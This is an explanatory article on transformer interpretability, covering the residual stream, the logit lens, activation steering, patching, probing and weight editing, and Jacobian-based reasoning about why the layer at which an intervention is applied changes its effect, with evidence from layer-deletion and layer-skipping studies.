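# Why the effect of an intervention on a language model depends on the layer where it is applied

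## Layers, the residual stream and four ways of testing a layer

A large language model computes its output through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, and researchers can intervene at any of them. The choice of layer often determines whether the intervention has any effect. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model that accepts text, sound and images and has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. While the model was writing, they added a vector for "joy" to its internal state at a single layer, and a separate classifier scored how joyful the text was. At layer 18, the vector raised the average probability of joy by 0.15. At layer 27, the last, a vector built and scaled in the same way raised it by 0.02, and so did a random vector of the same length. The layer 18 result comes from 30 prompts, and its confidence interval just includes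 zero, but a larger run at the same layer gave a rise of 0.19.

### From tokens to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 3.1 70B splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (2026), a paper by Lincroft, Chan and colleagues on a browser tool that lets non-experts run experiments on a model's internals. An embedding table then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, each vector has 3,584 entries.

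From this point on the model keeps one running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because the layers pass their results to one another through it and it does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer has added stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

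Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head computes three short vectors for every token, called the query, the key and the value. To update a token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with its own key and the key of every earlier token. It divides these scores by the square root of the number of entries in a key and converts them into weights that sum to one. It then takes the weighted sum of the values and maps it back to the full width of the residual stream. A mask blocks later tokens, so information only flows forward through the text.

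The feed-forward part, or MLP, processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix to get a much wider vector, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) associates MLPs with transforming features and recalling facts, and attention with routing information, though it presents this as a tendency rather than a strict division of labour.

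Before each part, the model normalizes the vector, which means that it rescales the numbers to a standard size. Only the copy that goes into the part changes; the residual stream itself keeps its length, which tends to grow from layer to layer. If h(l) is the residual stream as it enters layer l, the whole computation, which Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) set out in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, comes to this:

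a(l) = Attention(Norm(h(l)))

m(l) = MLP(Norm(h(l) + a(l)))

h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

In the last line, each layer adds a(l) and m(l) to the residual stream rather than replacing it, so the final vector equals the original embedding plus the sum of all the layers' contributions. GPT-J, an older open model, runs attention and the MLP in parallel, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) points out, so its MLP does not receive the attention output of the same layer. The sum still has the same form.

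After the last layer, the model normalizes the final vector once more and multiplies it by an output matrix, which gives one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and the model picks the next token from them. It then appends this token to the text and runs again. An 80-token answer takes 80 runs, and an intervention that stays switched on acts in every one.

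### The logit lens and normalized depth

The logit lens applies the model's output step early, at an intermediate layer. It computes the output matrix times Norm(h(l)) and lists the words with the highest scores. In one example from Lincroft and colleagues, applying the lens at layer 20 to the residual stream at the word "Tower", in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Csordás and colleagues applied the lens to every layer of Llama 3.1 70B and compared each readout with the model's actual prediction. The readouts began to approach the prediction only from about the middle layer.

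The lens can give misleading words for early layers because it works properly only if intermediate vectors have the format that the output step needs. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) cites work in which they do not. One remedy is the tuned lens, which adds a small linear translation for each layer, trained to bring the readout as close as possible to the final prediction. This makes early layers easier to read, but it also pulls the readout towards the model's eventual answer and away from intermediate steps. With either lens, a word that ranks first at layer 10 may no longer do so by layer 20.

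Layer numbers mean little across models of different sizes. Researchers therefore often use normalized depth, the number of a layer divided by the number of the last layer, so that the first layer has depth 0 and the last has depth 1. Layer 18 of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B lies at 18/27, or 0.67. In GPT-3, which has 96 layers, the same normalized depth falls near layer 63. (Some studies count from 1 or divide by the total number of layers, which shifts the values by a few hundredths in a model of this size.)

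Some evidence supports using normalized depth as a rough guide for comparing models. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from each layer of a shallow Qwen model to each layer of a deeper, separately trained one, and the best matches were between layers at the same relative depth. But a given function may not sit at the same fraction of the stack in every model, and a match between two models from one family is weaker evidence than a match between families would be.

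### Steering, patching, probing and editing

Most of the evidence about what individual layers do comes from four methods. Researchers can use any of them in a layer sweep, repeating the same measurement or intervention at every layer and comparing the results.

Activation steering adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs. Researchers usually build the vector from two sets of example texts, one with the wanted behaviour and one with its opposite. They record the residual stream at the chosen layer, average it over each set, and subtract the second average from the first to get the steering vector v. During generation, they replace h(l) with h(l) + αv, where α sets the strength of the intervention. Some studies state this strength in absolute terms and others as a share of the residual stream's length at that layer; in the joy experiment it was 12 per cent of that length.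 Researchers then measure the model's behaviour, for instance how often it refuses a request or how a classifier scores its text. A random vector of equal length is a good control.

A steering sweep produces a curve of effect against depth. It can require a lot of generated text, since every point needs new samples. Wang and colleagues generated 16,800 texts to cover 28 layers, three emotions and two doses. The curve is also hard to interpret, because most sweeps build a new vector at each layer. A weak effect can mean that the vector captured the behaviour poorly there, or that the vector was good but the downstream layers, those that run after the intervention, responded weakly to it. Using the same vector at every layer avoids comparing vectors of different quality, but that vector may fit only the layer it came from.

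Activation patching replaces an activation instead of adding to it. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two prompts. "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads the model to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" leads it to "Rome". The researcher runs both and stores the activations of the first. In a third run the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer and one token position it receives the stored activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves to "Paris", that single activation was enough to carry the difference between the prompts. A common score for the size of the effect is

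recovery = (M(patched) − M(target)) / (M(source) − M(target))

where M is some measure of the output, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the source is the Eiffel Tower run and the target is the unpatched Colosseum run. A recovery of 0 means that the patch did nothing and 1 that it transferred the whole difference. Values outside this range do occur, and the score becomes unstable when the two original runs hardly differ, as Barez and colleagues warn.

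A patching sweep usually covers token positions as well as layers, and produces a grid that shows at which positions and layers the decisive information sits. If patching a cell has no effect, the information may be somewhere else, or the model may hold a second copy that the patch didn't change. Some experiments replace the activation with a zero vector or an average over many texts, which tests the effect of removing information rather than replacing it with other information.

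Probing does not change the model. The researcher collects activations from one layer for many labelled texts, such as true and false statements, and trains a small classifier to recover the label. A linear probe computes W·h(l) + b, with W and b fitted to the examples, and converts the result into a prediction. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on texts it was not trained on. A sweep trains a separate probe for each layer and shows at what depth the property becomes easy to extract. Linear probes are the usual choice because a more powerful classifier may pick out features that the network does not use, a risk that *Probing Classifiers* (2021) discusses, drawing on earlier work. As another safeguard, researchers can train the same probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy reflects the probe's capacity more than the layer's content.

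Weight editing changes the stored parameters, so it affects every later input. The best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), targets a single fact. It adds a matrix to the second weight matrix of one layer's MLP. The added matrix has rank one, so it is the product of a column vector u and a row vector w. If the MLP's inner vector is k, the edit changes the MLP's output by u times the number w·k. The change is always along u, and it is large only when k resembles w. With a suitable choice of u and w, the edited model might answer that the Colosseum is in Paris, while most of its other answers stay the same.

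Researchers judge such an edit by whether the model gives the new answer, including when the question is reworded, and by how much the edit damages unrelated facts and general ability. A sweep makes the same edit at each layer in turn and compares these scores. In ordinary use, the method selects its layer through causal tracing instead of a sweep. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that adds noise to the input and then restores the clean activations one layer at a time. The layer where this best restores a fact is assumed to be the right layer to edit.

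### Holding information, using it and controlling behaviour

That assumption links two properties of a layer that don't always occur together. The model uses information at a layer if its output depends on that information, and a layer offers control if a change made there reliably alters behaviour. Probing tests a third property, whether the layer holds information, which means that someone can recover it from the activations there.

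A probe can succeed at a layer by reading information that no later layer uses, because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers have added. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the general point that probing establishes a correlation with something upstream, whereas use depends on the role the activity plays downstream. A probe can also fail when the information is present but in a form it cannot extract, so *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats failure as weak evidence of absence.

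One way to get from holding to using is amnesic probing. The researcher takes the direction w along which a probe separates the two classes and removes it from the activation:

h′ = h − (h·w / w·w) w

If the model then does worse at a task, the removed information probably mattered, although imperfect removal can also damage other information. If performance doesn't change, the information may still have mattered, because the model may also have it in another direction or on another path.

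Barez and colleagues caution that a mechanism that has passed causal tests does not necessarily give reliable control over behaviour, since other parts of the network may compensate for the change. A steering vector can also work through pathways that the model does not ordinarily use, so successful steering does not show how the model produces the behaviour without intervention. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the emotion probes scored highest at the last layer, but the joy vector did no better there than a random one.

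## What the architecture implies about a change made at a given layer

Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so we can work out a good deal about what happens to an added vector before running any steering experiment. This helps us distinguish differences between layers that result from the transformer's design from those that depend on what a particular model has learned, but it doesn't tell us which layer to choose.

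### The direct term and the downstream responses

Suppose that a researcher adds a small vector d to h(l), the residual stream as it enters layer l. The stream now carries d, but the layer also receives a different input, so its own output changes as well. For small d this second change is close to J(l)d. Here J(l) is the layer's Jacobian, a matrix of the rates at which each entry of the layer's output changes with each entry of its input. The stream that leaves the layer has therefore changed by

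d + J(l)d = (I + J(l)) d

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. The next layer receives this changed stream and responds in the same way. In a model with layers 0 to L−1, the change in the final stream is

Δh(L) ≈ (I + J(L−1)) ··· (I + J(l+1)) (I + J(l)) d

Multiplying out the brackets makes the formula easier to interpret. With three layers left to run, numbered 1 to 3, it becomes

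d + J(1)d + J(2)d + J(3)d + J(2)J(1)d + J(3)J(1)d + J(3)J(2)d + J(3)J(2)J(1)d

The first term of the expansion is d itself, which the residual stream carries to the end. The next three are the responses of single layers to d, and the rest are the responses of later layers to the resulting changes in earlier layers' outputs. For example, J(2)J(1)d is layer 2's response to the change in layer 1's output. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) uses an expansion of this form to explain why very deep residual networks can be trained.

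The direct term is the same vector whichever layer d was added at, but the responses differ, and the total number of terms doubles with each additional layer the vector passes through. A vector added to the output of layer 18 in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B passes through nine more layers, which gives one direct term and 511 response terms. A vector added to the output of layer 27, the last, has only the direct term, so it can raise the logits of some tokens and lower those of others, but it cannot change anything the model computes before that point. If it were added to the input of layer 27 instead, there would still be one response term, and papers differ in which of the two they mean by "at layer 27".

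The product may amplify, preserve or shrink a given change, so earlier changes do not necessarily have larger effects. *AG-REPA* (2026) derives the same product for a model that generates audio and makes the same point. The responses can point in the same direction as d, in unrelated directions, or against it, as they do when later layers correct a change.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact Jacobians at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 text samples. In Llama, the size of the response matrix J(l) relative to the full matrix I + J(l) fell from 0.96 in early layers to 0.52 in late ones, so late layers alter a change less before passing it on.

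They also multiplied together the matrices from a given layer to the end and calculated the effective rank of the product, which is roughly the number of directions that account for most of its action. In Llama, the effective rank was about 436 out of a possible 4,096 for the last layer alone, and 6.7 for the whole stack. A vector added early therefore has a much larger effect if it lies along one of those few directions. Training produces most of this concentration. In OLMo, the effective rank of the whole stack fell from about 326 before training to 42 after it.

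However, effective rank is a relative measure. It falls when a few directions grow much faster than the others, even if the others don't shrink, so an effective rank of 6.7 does not mean that all but seven directions are lost.

### From the final stream to the prediction

The usual measure of how far an intervention has moved a model's prediction is the KL divergence. If p(i) is the probability of token i before the intervention and q(i) its probability afterwards, the KL divergence is the sum over all tokens of p(i) log(p(i)/q(i)). It is zero when nothing has changed. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, show that for a small change d

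KL ≈ ½ d′J′FJd

In this formula, J without a layer number is the whole downstream map, the product of the brackets above followed by the final normalization. The prime marks a transpose. F is the Fisher information matrix of the output distribution. It equals the covariance of the output matrix's rows w(i), where w(i) is the row for token i and is weighted by that token's current probability. Jd is the change in the final vector, and F converts it into a change in the prediction.

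For vectors added just before the output matrix, *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes the same quantity more simply as half the variance of the changes in the logits, weighted by the original probabilities. Raising every logit by the same amount gives zero variance and therefore has no effect. Suppose a vector raises one logit by 1 and there are only two possible tokens. If both have a probability of 0.5, the variance is 0.25 and the formula gives a KL divergence of 0.125, close to the exact value of 0.120. If one has a probability of 0.99, the formula gives only 0.005. The same vector at the same layer can therefore change one prediction much more than another. The formula also implies that doubling the size of a small vector quadruples the KL divergence.

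Wang, Zhao and colleagues measured the effective rank of the combined matrix J′FJ in three models. In GPT-2 Small, whose vectors have 768 entries, it was 18 at layer 3, 29 at layer 6, 117 at layer 9 and 131 at layer 11. For Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B they had to use an approximation that keeps only 50 directions, and within those the effective rank was between 3 and 6 at every layer tested. Most directions in the residual stream therefore barely affect the next token. A random vector is a weaker control than it looks, because most of its length is likely to lie in those directions. KL divergence also counts every change in the prediction, including unwanted ones, so a layer where it is large is not necessarily a good layer for steering.

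### How far the linear approximation holds

All of this assumes that d is small, but the changes made in steering experiments often aren't. The joy vector in the opening example was 12 per cent as long as the stream it was added to. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) worked out the approximation inside a single MLP and found that the neglected terms grow with the square of the change, so doubling the change doubles the predicted response and roughly quadruples the error.

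The most direct measurements suggest that the linear approximation is decent for modest changes. *Chaos in reason* (2026) tracked small displacements of one token's vector through a language model. The displacements grew in the first few layers, stayed about level in the middle and shrank near the end. In the middle layers, their size was almost exactly proportional to their initial size, with a fitted exponent of 0.993, compared with 1 for a linear system. For changes to weights rather than activations, *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) reports that a first-order calculation reproduced 89.7 per cent of the changes in OLMo-3-7B's top-ranked token, and a smaller share as the weight changes got larger.

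A Jacobian measured on one prompt may be less useful on another, depending on the layer. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) computed 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B, each from a different input, and compared their dominant directions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle, where even prompts on a single subject gave only about 0.5.

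They then used Jacobians computed in advance to choose steering vectors for all layers. In Gemma-2-2B this cut the share of toxic continuations from 4.2 to 0.2 per cent, while the best competing method reached 0.5 per cent. The text became less natural, as measured by another model's perplexity, which rose from 9.0 to 12.3. This is encouraging but indirect evidence for linearity, since the method measures the actual activation at every layer and corrects its errors as it goes. A fixed linear map is least reliable in the middle layers, where steering is often applied.

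Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that the KL formula can give the right direction even for steps far too large for its KL value to be reliable. They calculated a radius within which the formula is guaranteed to be accurate, and tested it on small synthetic models where the exact answer is known. Typical steps were 82 to 1,183 times the radius, depending on the model, but the formula's direction still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.997 with the best direction.

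Experiments on real models steered verb forms, for instance from "run" to "runs", and measured the side effects on all other words. Replacing J′FJ with the identity matrix, which treats all directions as equally important, made the median side effect 1.3 times as large in GPT-2 Small. At early and middle layers, the factor was 1.8 in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 in Qwen3-8B. About three quarters of the way through the two larger models, the advantage of using J′FJ was no longer significant.

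At very large doses, the behaviour becomes simple again. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) gives the steered logits exactly as the output matrix times Norm(h(l) + αv + R(α)), where R(α) collects what the downstream layers add. Because each layer normalizes its input, R(α) stays bounded as α grows. The direct term αv therefore comes to dominate, and the prediction converges to what the logit lens would give for v alone, whatever the prompt.

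Results from eleven models were consistent with this. At α = 200, a vector for joy produced top-ranked tokens such as "happiness" and "laughter". Vectors from middle and late layers produced words more closely related to the target concept than vectors from early layers did. When α is this large, the choice of layer matters only because it determines which vector the researcher extracts.

### Equal doses and unequal shares

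Figliolia and Millidge argue that late layers are weaker because the residual stream grows with depth, and an update of a given size changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. The residual stream also grows with depth in Llama 3.1 70B. This does not mean that late steering vectors must be weaker too, as a made-up example will show.

Suppose the stream has a length of 10, 20, 40 and 80 at four depths, the last being the output. A researcher adds a vector at one of these depths, and the later layers' outputs don't change in response, so only the direct term is left. The table compares a vector of fixed length 8 with one scaled to 20 per cent of the stream's length at the depth where it is added.

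| Length of stream where the vector is added | Fixed vector (length 8) as share of local stream | Fixed vector as share of output | Length of a 20% dose | 20% dose as share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 10% | 2 | 2.5% |
| 20 | 40% | 10% | 4 | 5% |
| 40 | 20% | 10% | 8 | 10% |
| 80 (output) | 10% | 10% | 16 | 20% |

The fixed vector makes up 80 per cent of the stream when added at the first depth and 10 per cent when added at the last, but it makes up 10 per cent of the output in every case. The model's own additions to the stream dilute the vector by the same amount whether they come before or after it. Growth in the stream's norm therefore does not, by itself, make a late edit weaker than an early one.

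It does affect how later layers respond. For a small d, normalization removes the part of d that is parallel to the stream and divides the rest by the stream's length. A layer therefore responds to d as a share of its input, so the early vector in the example, at 80 per cent, is likely to cause a much larger response than the late one.

Suppose next that the responses multiply the vector's final size by 3, 2, 1.5 and 1 at the four depths. The fixed vector now arrives as 30, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of the output, so early layers look best. The 20 per cent dose arrives as 7.5, 10, 15 and 20 per cent, so late layers look best. The two curves come from the same model and differ only in the rule for scaling the vector. If steering collapses at late layers in a sweep with fixed coefficients, the growth of the stream is therefore not a sufficient explanation, and a sweep with relative doses may give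 a different result.

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) uses relative doses, multiplying each vector by the average length of the stream at the tokens it changes. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) held the absolute length constant. In 72 cases where a perturbed input had disrupted a model, it added a vector pointing back towards the undisturbed activation, at one of six layers. Later edits generally had larger effects, with the model's margin improving by an average of 0.02 at layer 40, 0.16 at layer 50, 0.47 at layer 54 and 0.42 at layer 56. A fixed length equalizes the direct share, so the rise must come from the vectors themselves, which differed between layers, or from how later layers responded to them.

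By the same reasoning, dilution can't explain why the layer 27 vector failed in the joy experiment. The doses were set relative to the size of the stream, so if the stream grows between layers 18 and 27, the layer 27 vector had at least as large a direct share of the output as the layer 18 vector.

During training, the change caused by skipping a layer can also grow while later layers become less sensitive to changes of a given relative size. Tao, Cheng and Xie skipped single layers in six training runs of the small model Pythia-160M (*Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, 2026). Between an early stage of training and the final one, the skipped layer's contribution grew from 39 to 59 per cent of the stream's size. When they rescaled the changes to the same relative size at both stages, the average effect on the output fell slightly,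 from 0.029 to 0.026 on a measure similar to KL divergence. Skipping a layer did more damage in the fully trained model because the layer was contributing more, even though the layers after it had become a little less sensitive. The effect of the rescaled changes also varied with their strength and direction, so no single number describes how sensitive the rest of the model is.

### Changing direction and changing length

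Because of normalization, multiplying the whole residual stream by 1.2 at some layer doesn't change the input to that layer's attention. The only immediate effect is that what the stream already contains counts for more relative to what the model adds later. Scaling the stream after the last layer has no effect, because the final normalization cancels the factor. Changing the stream's direction, by contrast, changes the input to every later layer.

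In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) compared the two kinds of change in Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model. One intervention changed the length of the residual stream vector but not its direction, and the other rotated the vector in a random direction without changing its length. They chose the scaling factor and the rotation angle so that both interventions moved the vector by the same distance, and applied the change to all tokens at each of layers 8 to 15. The vector's length at these layers is usually 15 to 25.

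At a distance of 1, turning the stream raised the model's loss on ordinary sentences by 0.37 and rescaling it raised the loss by 0.009, a ratio of about 43. The ratio fell to 5.4 at a distance of 5 and to 1.4 at 20, where both interventions largely wrecked the predictions. We would expect this pattern from normalization.

A test of grammar gave the opposite result. Without intervention, the model preferred sentences like "The dogs run" to ones like "The dogs runs" 89.5 per cent of the time. At a distance of 5, turning the stream lowered this to 87.9 per cent, while rescaling the stream lowered it to 69.1 per cent. Vardhan and Teja found a weak correlation (0.14) between the length of a token's vector and the token's depth in the grammatical structure of the sentence. Rescaling mostly destroyed this correlation, and they suggest that subject-verb agreement depends on this information about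 depth. The test covers only subject-verb agreement, with 200 pairs of sentences.

A displacement of 5 at layer 8 grew to 124 by the last layer if it was a turn and to 39 if it was a rescaling. Part of this growth occurred because the researchers disturbed eight layers in a row. In a further experiment, they replaced the disturbed attention outputs with those from a clean run, which undid 28 per cent of the extra loss from turning but only 15 per cent of that from rescaling. Restoring the normalized inputs undid 14 per cent of the extra loss from turning and 30 per cent of that from rescaling. Most of the extra loss from either kind of change came through neither the attention outputs nor the normalized inputs.

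The results on loss held in the larger Pythia-1.4B and in OPT-1.3B, but in TinyLlama-1.1B rescaling did about five times as much damage as turning at small distances. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalization causes the difference. Pythia and OPT use LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the entries before rescaling them, and TinyLlama uses RMSNorm, which only rescales. Normalization type can't be the whole explanation, because both types cancel a change of length. A fixed distance may also be a larger share of the stream in one model than in another. So far, direction has been found to matter more than length only in some models.

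### How a change reaches other tokens

Within one run of the model, only attention can carry a change from one token to another, and only to a later one. If a researcher changes the output of layer l at one token, attention heads in downstream layers can carry the change to later tokens through that token's new keys and values. One downstream layer is enough to carry the change to the end of a long prompt, unless its attention is restricted to nearby tokens.

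Changing the last layer's output at a word in the middle of a prompt has no effect on the answer, because the model chooses the next token from the final position only and there is no later attention to carry the change there. This is true of every standard transformer, whatever it has learned.

The choice of tokens can change how an intervention's effect varies with layer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues add their vector at every position of the prompt, whereas Skifstad and colleagues change only the last one. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* adds its vectors only at the tokens that represent an image, before the model starts to answer, so they can affect the answer only through attention in later layers. Such an intervention has no effect on the answer if it is applied after the last attention layer, although one at the final position still can.

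How much of a change reaches later tokens has to be measured. *Latent Undertow* (2026) introduced single typing errors into prompts for three models. At the position of the error, the activation turned by 43 to 56 degrees on average. Within about ten tokens, the change had fallen below 15 per cent of that, even though a typing error enters before the first layer and can spread at every layer. But these figures are averages over directions and tokens, and a small change can still be decisive if it carries the one piece of information needed at a later token.

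The other route is the generated text. If an intervention changes which token the model picks, every layer processes the new token in the next forward pass. Even a vector at the last layer can influence a whole answer this way. If it leads the model to produce a cheerful word, the model then continues a text that contains that word. Unlike a vector at an earlier layer, however, it cannot directly alter the keys and values that later tokens attend to. This may partly explain why, in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a vector trained for the last layer worked differently from those trained for all other layers.

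Experimenters can block the second route by giving the model a fixed text and recording only its predictions at each position, as Tao and colleagues did. Scores for freely written answers, like those in the joy experiment, reflect both routes, so the layer with the largest effect on the next token may not have the largest effect on a paragraph.

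## Experiments that remove, skip or swap layers

An added vector acts through the layers that run after it, so knowing what those layers normally do helps explain its effect. Researchers can study a layer's role by removing it. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so removing a layer only requires leaving out that addition. The next layer then receives a vector that differs somewhat from its usual input but still contains the outputs of earlier layers.

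In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) deleted one layer at a time from Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 32 layers, and measured how well it predicted ordinary text. Only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely worsened the predictions. Researchers had found much the same in 2016 in residual networks that classify images.

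### Deleting and reordering layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer in turn in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, and swapped each pair of adjacent layers. On a million tokens of text, the altered models kept 72 to 95 per cent of the original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. The first layer was again an exception, because deleting it made the models spread their probability over very many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia but not in GPT-2. In the middle layers, a swap did less harm than a deletion, presumably because both layers still contribute something useful even when their inputs differ slightly from those they received in training.

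Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, made larger changes, mainly to Llama 2 7B. They took a block of middle layers and either skipped it, ran it in reverse or random order, ran all its layers in parallel on the same input and averaged the results, or replaced every layer in it with a copy of the central one. Random order did the least damage, followed by reverse order, parallel running and skipping. Copying the central layer did by far the most damage, though it should have done none if the middle layers were interchangeable. The middle layers therefore seem to do different work while sharing a format for reading and writing the residual stream.

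Each middle layer may also change the residual stream only slightly. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Pythia-410M the first and last layers rotate the stream by close to 90 degrees, while most middle layers rotate it by only about 25 degrees. Across Pythia models of different depths, the average rotation per middle layer was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, so deleting one middle layer from a deeper model removes a smaller change.

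Liu and colleagues suggest that the middle layers work like an ensemble, in which each layer adds a noisy estimate of a similar correction and the errors partly cancel. Averaging should make the error fall in proportion to 1/depth. When they fitted a formula to about 200 training runs, the part of the loss that depends on depth fell as depth to the power −1.2 ± 0.3. This account may also help explain why copies did so badly, since copies of one layer repeat the same errors, so the errors don't cancel.

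### The four-stage hypothesis

From their deletions and several other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed that language models process text in four stages.

The earliest layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names, a process called detokenization. These layers attend disproportionately to the previous five tokens. For example, one attention head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B moves information from the earlier tokens of a long word to its last token.

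The next stage, feature engineering, lasts until about the middle of the model. Probes for properties such as places and dates improve a lot during this stage, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction.

In the prediction ensembling stage, which starts about halfway through the layers, the model converts these features into candidates for the next token. Lad and colleagues counted "prediction neurons", MLP neurons whose output strongly raises the logits of a particular set of tokens. These neurons appear around the midpoint and are most common at about 85 per cent of the model's depth. They seem to work in groups, since a probe trained on several of them together predicted whether the next token would be "-ing" better than a probe trained on any single one.

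Residual sharpening takes place in the last few layers, where neurons that lower the logits of particular tokens ("suppression neurons") outnumber prediction neurons. These layers may remove features that are no longer useful and adjust the model's confidence.

The deletions support only part of this scheme. They distinguish the two ends of the stack from the middle, but deleting almost any middle layer has little effect, so they can't show where feature engineering gives way to prediction ensembling. The evidence for that boundary comes from the logit lens and the neuron counts. Lad and colleagues call the boundaries fuzzy and warn that averages over many tokens may hide different patterns for particular kinds of token.

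Later results fit the general outline. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short stories about families that end just before a word such as "daughter". In several model families, words for relatives began to get a high probability under the logit lens about two thirds of the way up. But in the last layers their probability usually fell again, and the distribution became more spread out. Lad and colleagues had seen a similar rise in entropy in some Pythia models. "Sharpening" is therefore a misleading name for what the last layers do in some models, where their effect looks more like a correction for overconfidence.

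### Which later computations depend on a layer

Csordás and colleagues measured how much each of the 80 layers in Llama 3.1 70B affects the layers after it. Most of their main results come from ten randomly chosen problems from GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

They first compared the length of each layer's contribution, c(l) = a(l) + m(l), with the length of the stream h(l). The ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers.

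Some decline is expected because the stream accumulates the layers' outputs. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that if every layer added an independent vector of length 1, the stream would have a length of about √n after n layers. The 80th layer would then add a vector only about 11 per cent as long as the stream. Layers could compensate by adding longer vectors, but weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, discourages this. In this calculation, though, the percentage falls gradually, from 17 at layer 35 to 15 at layer 45, so accumulation alone doesn't explain a sharp drop.

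The stream grows much more in some models than in others. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports growth by a factor of 4.3 across the layers it analysed in GPT-2 Small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B. The size of a fixed-length steering vector relative to the stream therefore falls much more between early and late layers in the Qwen model than in the Gemma model.

Csordás and colleagues next computed the cosine similarity between c(l) and h(l). A positive value means that the layer strengthens what is already in the stream, a negative value means that it partly erases that content, and a value near zero means that it writes in a new direction. The values were positive for a short stretch near the start, then negative for most layers in the first half. They turned positive again near the middle, at about the point where the contributions shrink. This pattern is suggestive, but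 a single cosine similarity can't show whether a layer erases one feature while writing another.

The skipping experiment is more direct. The researchers run a prompt normally and store the stream at every layer. They then run it again without layer s, so that h(s+1) = h(s), and let the later layers respond. If c(l) is the normal contribution of a later layer l and c′(l) its contribution in the second run, the effect of s on l is

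‖c(l) − c′(l)‖ / ‖c(l)‖

A value of 0 means that layer l's output is unchanged, and a value of 1 means that it has changed by as much as its own length. Csordás and colleagues took the maximum over all tokens and prompts because some layers may matter only occasionally. A low value is therefore stronger evidence of a small effect than a low average would be, but a high value may come from a single token.

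Skipping a layer in the first half of the model considerably changed the later layers' contributions. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, but changed the current prediction about as much. The late layers therefore seem to make important contributions to the prediction that depend little on one another.

In a second version, the researchers skipped the layer only at tokens up to a chosen position. They measured the effect on later tokens, which the change can reach only through attention. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model now had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. Skipping a layer in the first half clearly affected both later layers' contributions and the predictions for later tokens.

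They also replaced the entire stream at one token and one layer with an average taken over many GSM8K tokens, which removes whatever is specific to that token. In a simple arithmetic problem, this replacement had an effect at every token until about the middle of the model and almost none afterwards. The result for a question with two reasoning steps was less clear, but replacements in the second half of the model again had little effect.

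At about the same depth, the overlap between the top five tokens in the logit lens readout and the top five in the final prediction rises sharply. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half of the model gathers and combines information, while the second half mostly refines the prediction for the current token and computes little that later tokens use.

### How general the two halves are

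They repeated the main measurements on Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, on the instruction-tuned 70B model, and on Qwen3 8B, 14B and 32B. The Llama models closely matched the original result. Instruction tuning somewhat increased every layer's effect on later tokens but left the difference between the model's two halves intact. The effect was weaker in the Qwen models. In Qwen3 32B, unlike the others, the early layers depended little on each other, and the model began to combine information across tokens only at around layer 40 of 64. After that, all the earlier layers' contributions seemed to matter.

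*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) repeated the skipping test on models trained on protein sequences and found that late layers again usually had little effect on later computation. The pattern was less clear in one model, ESM3, where many early layers also had small effects.

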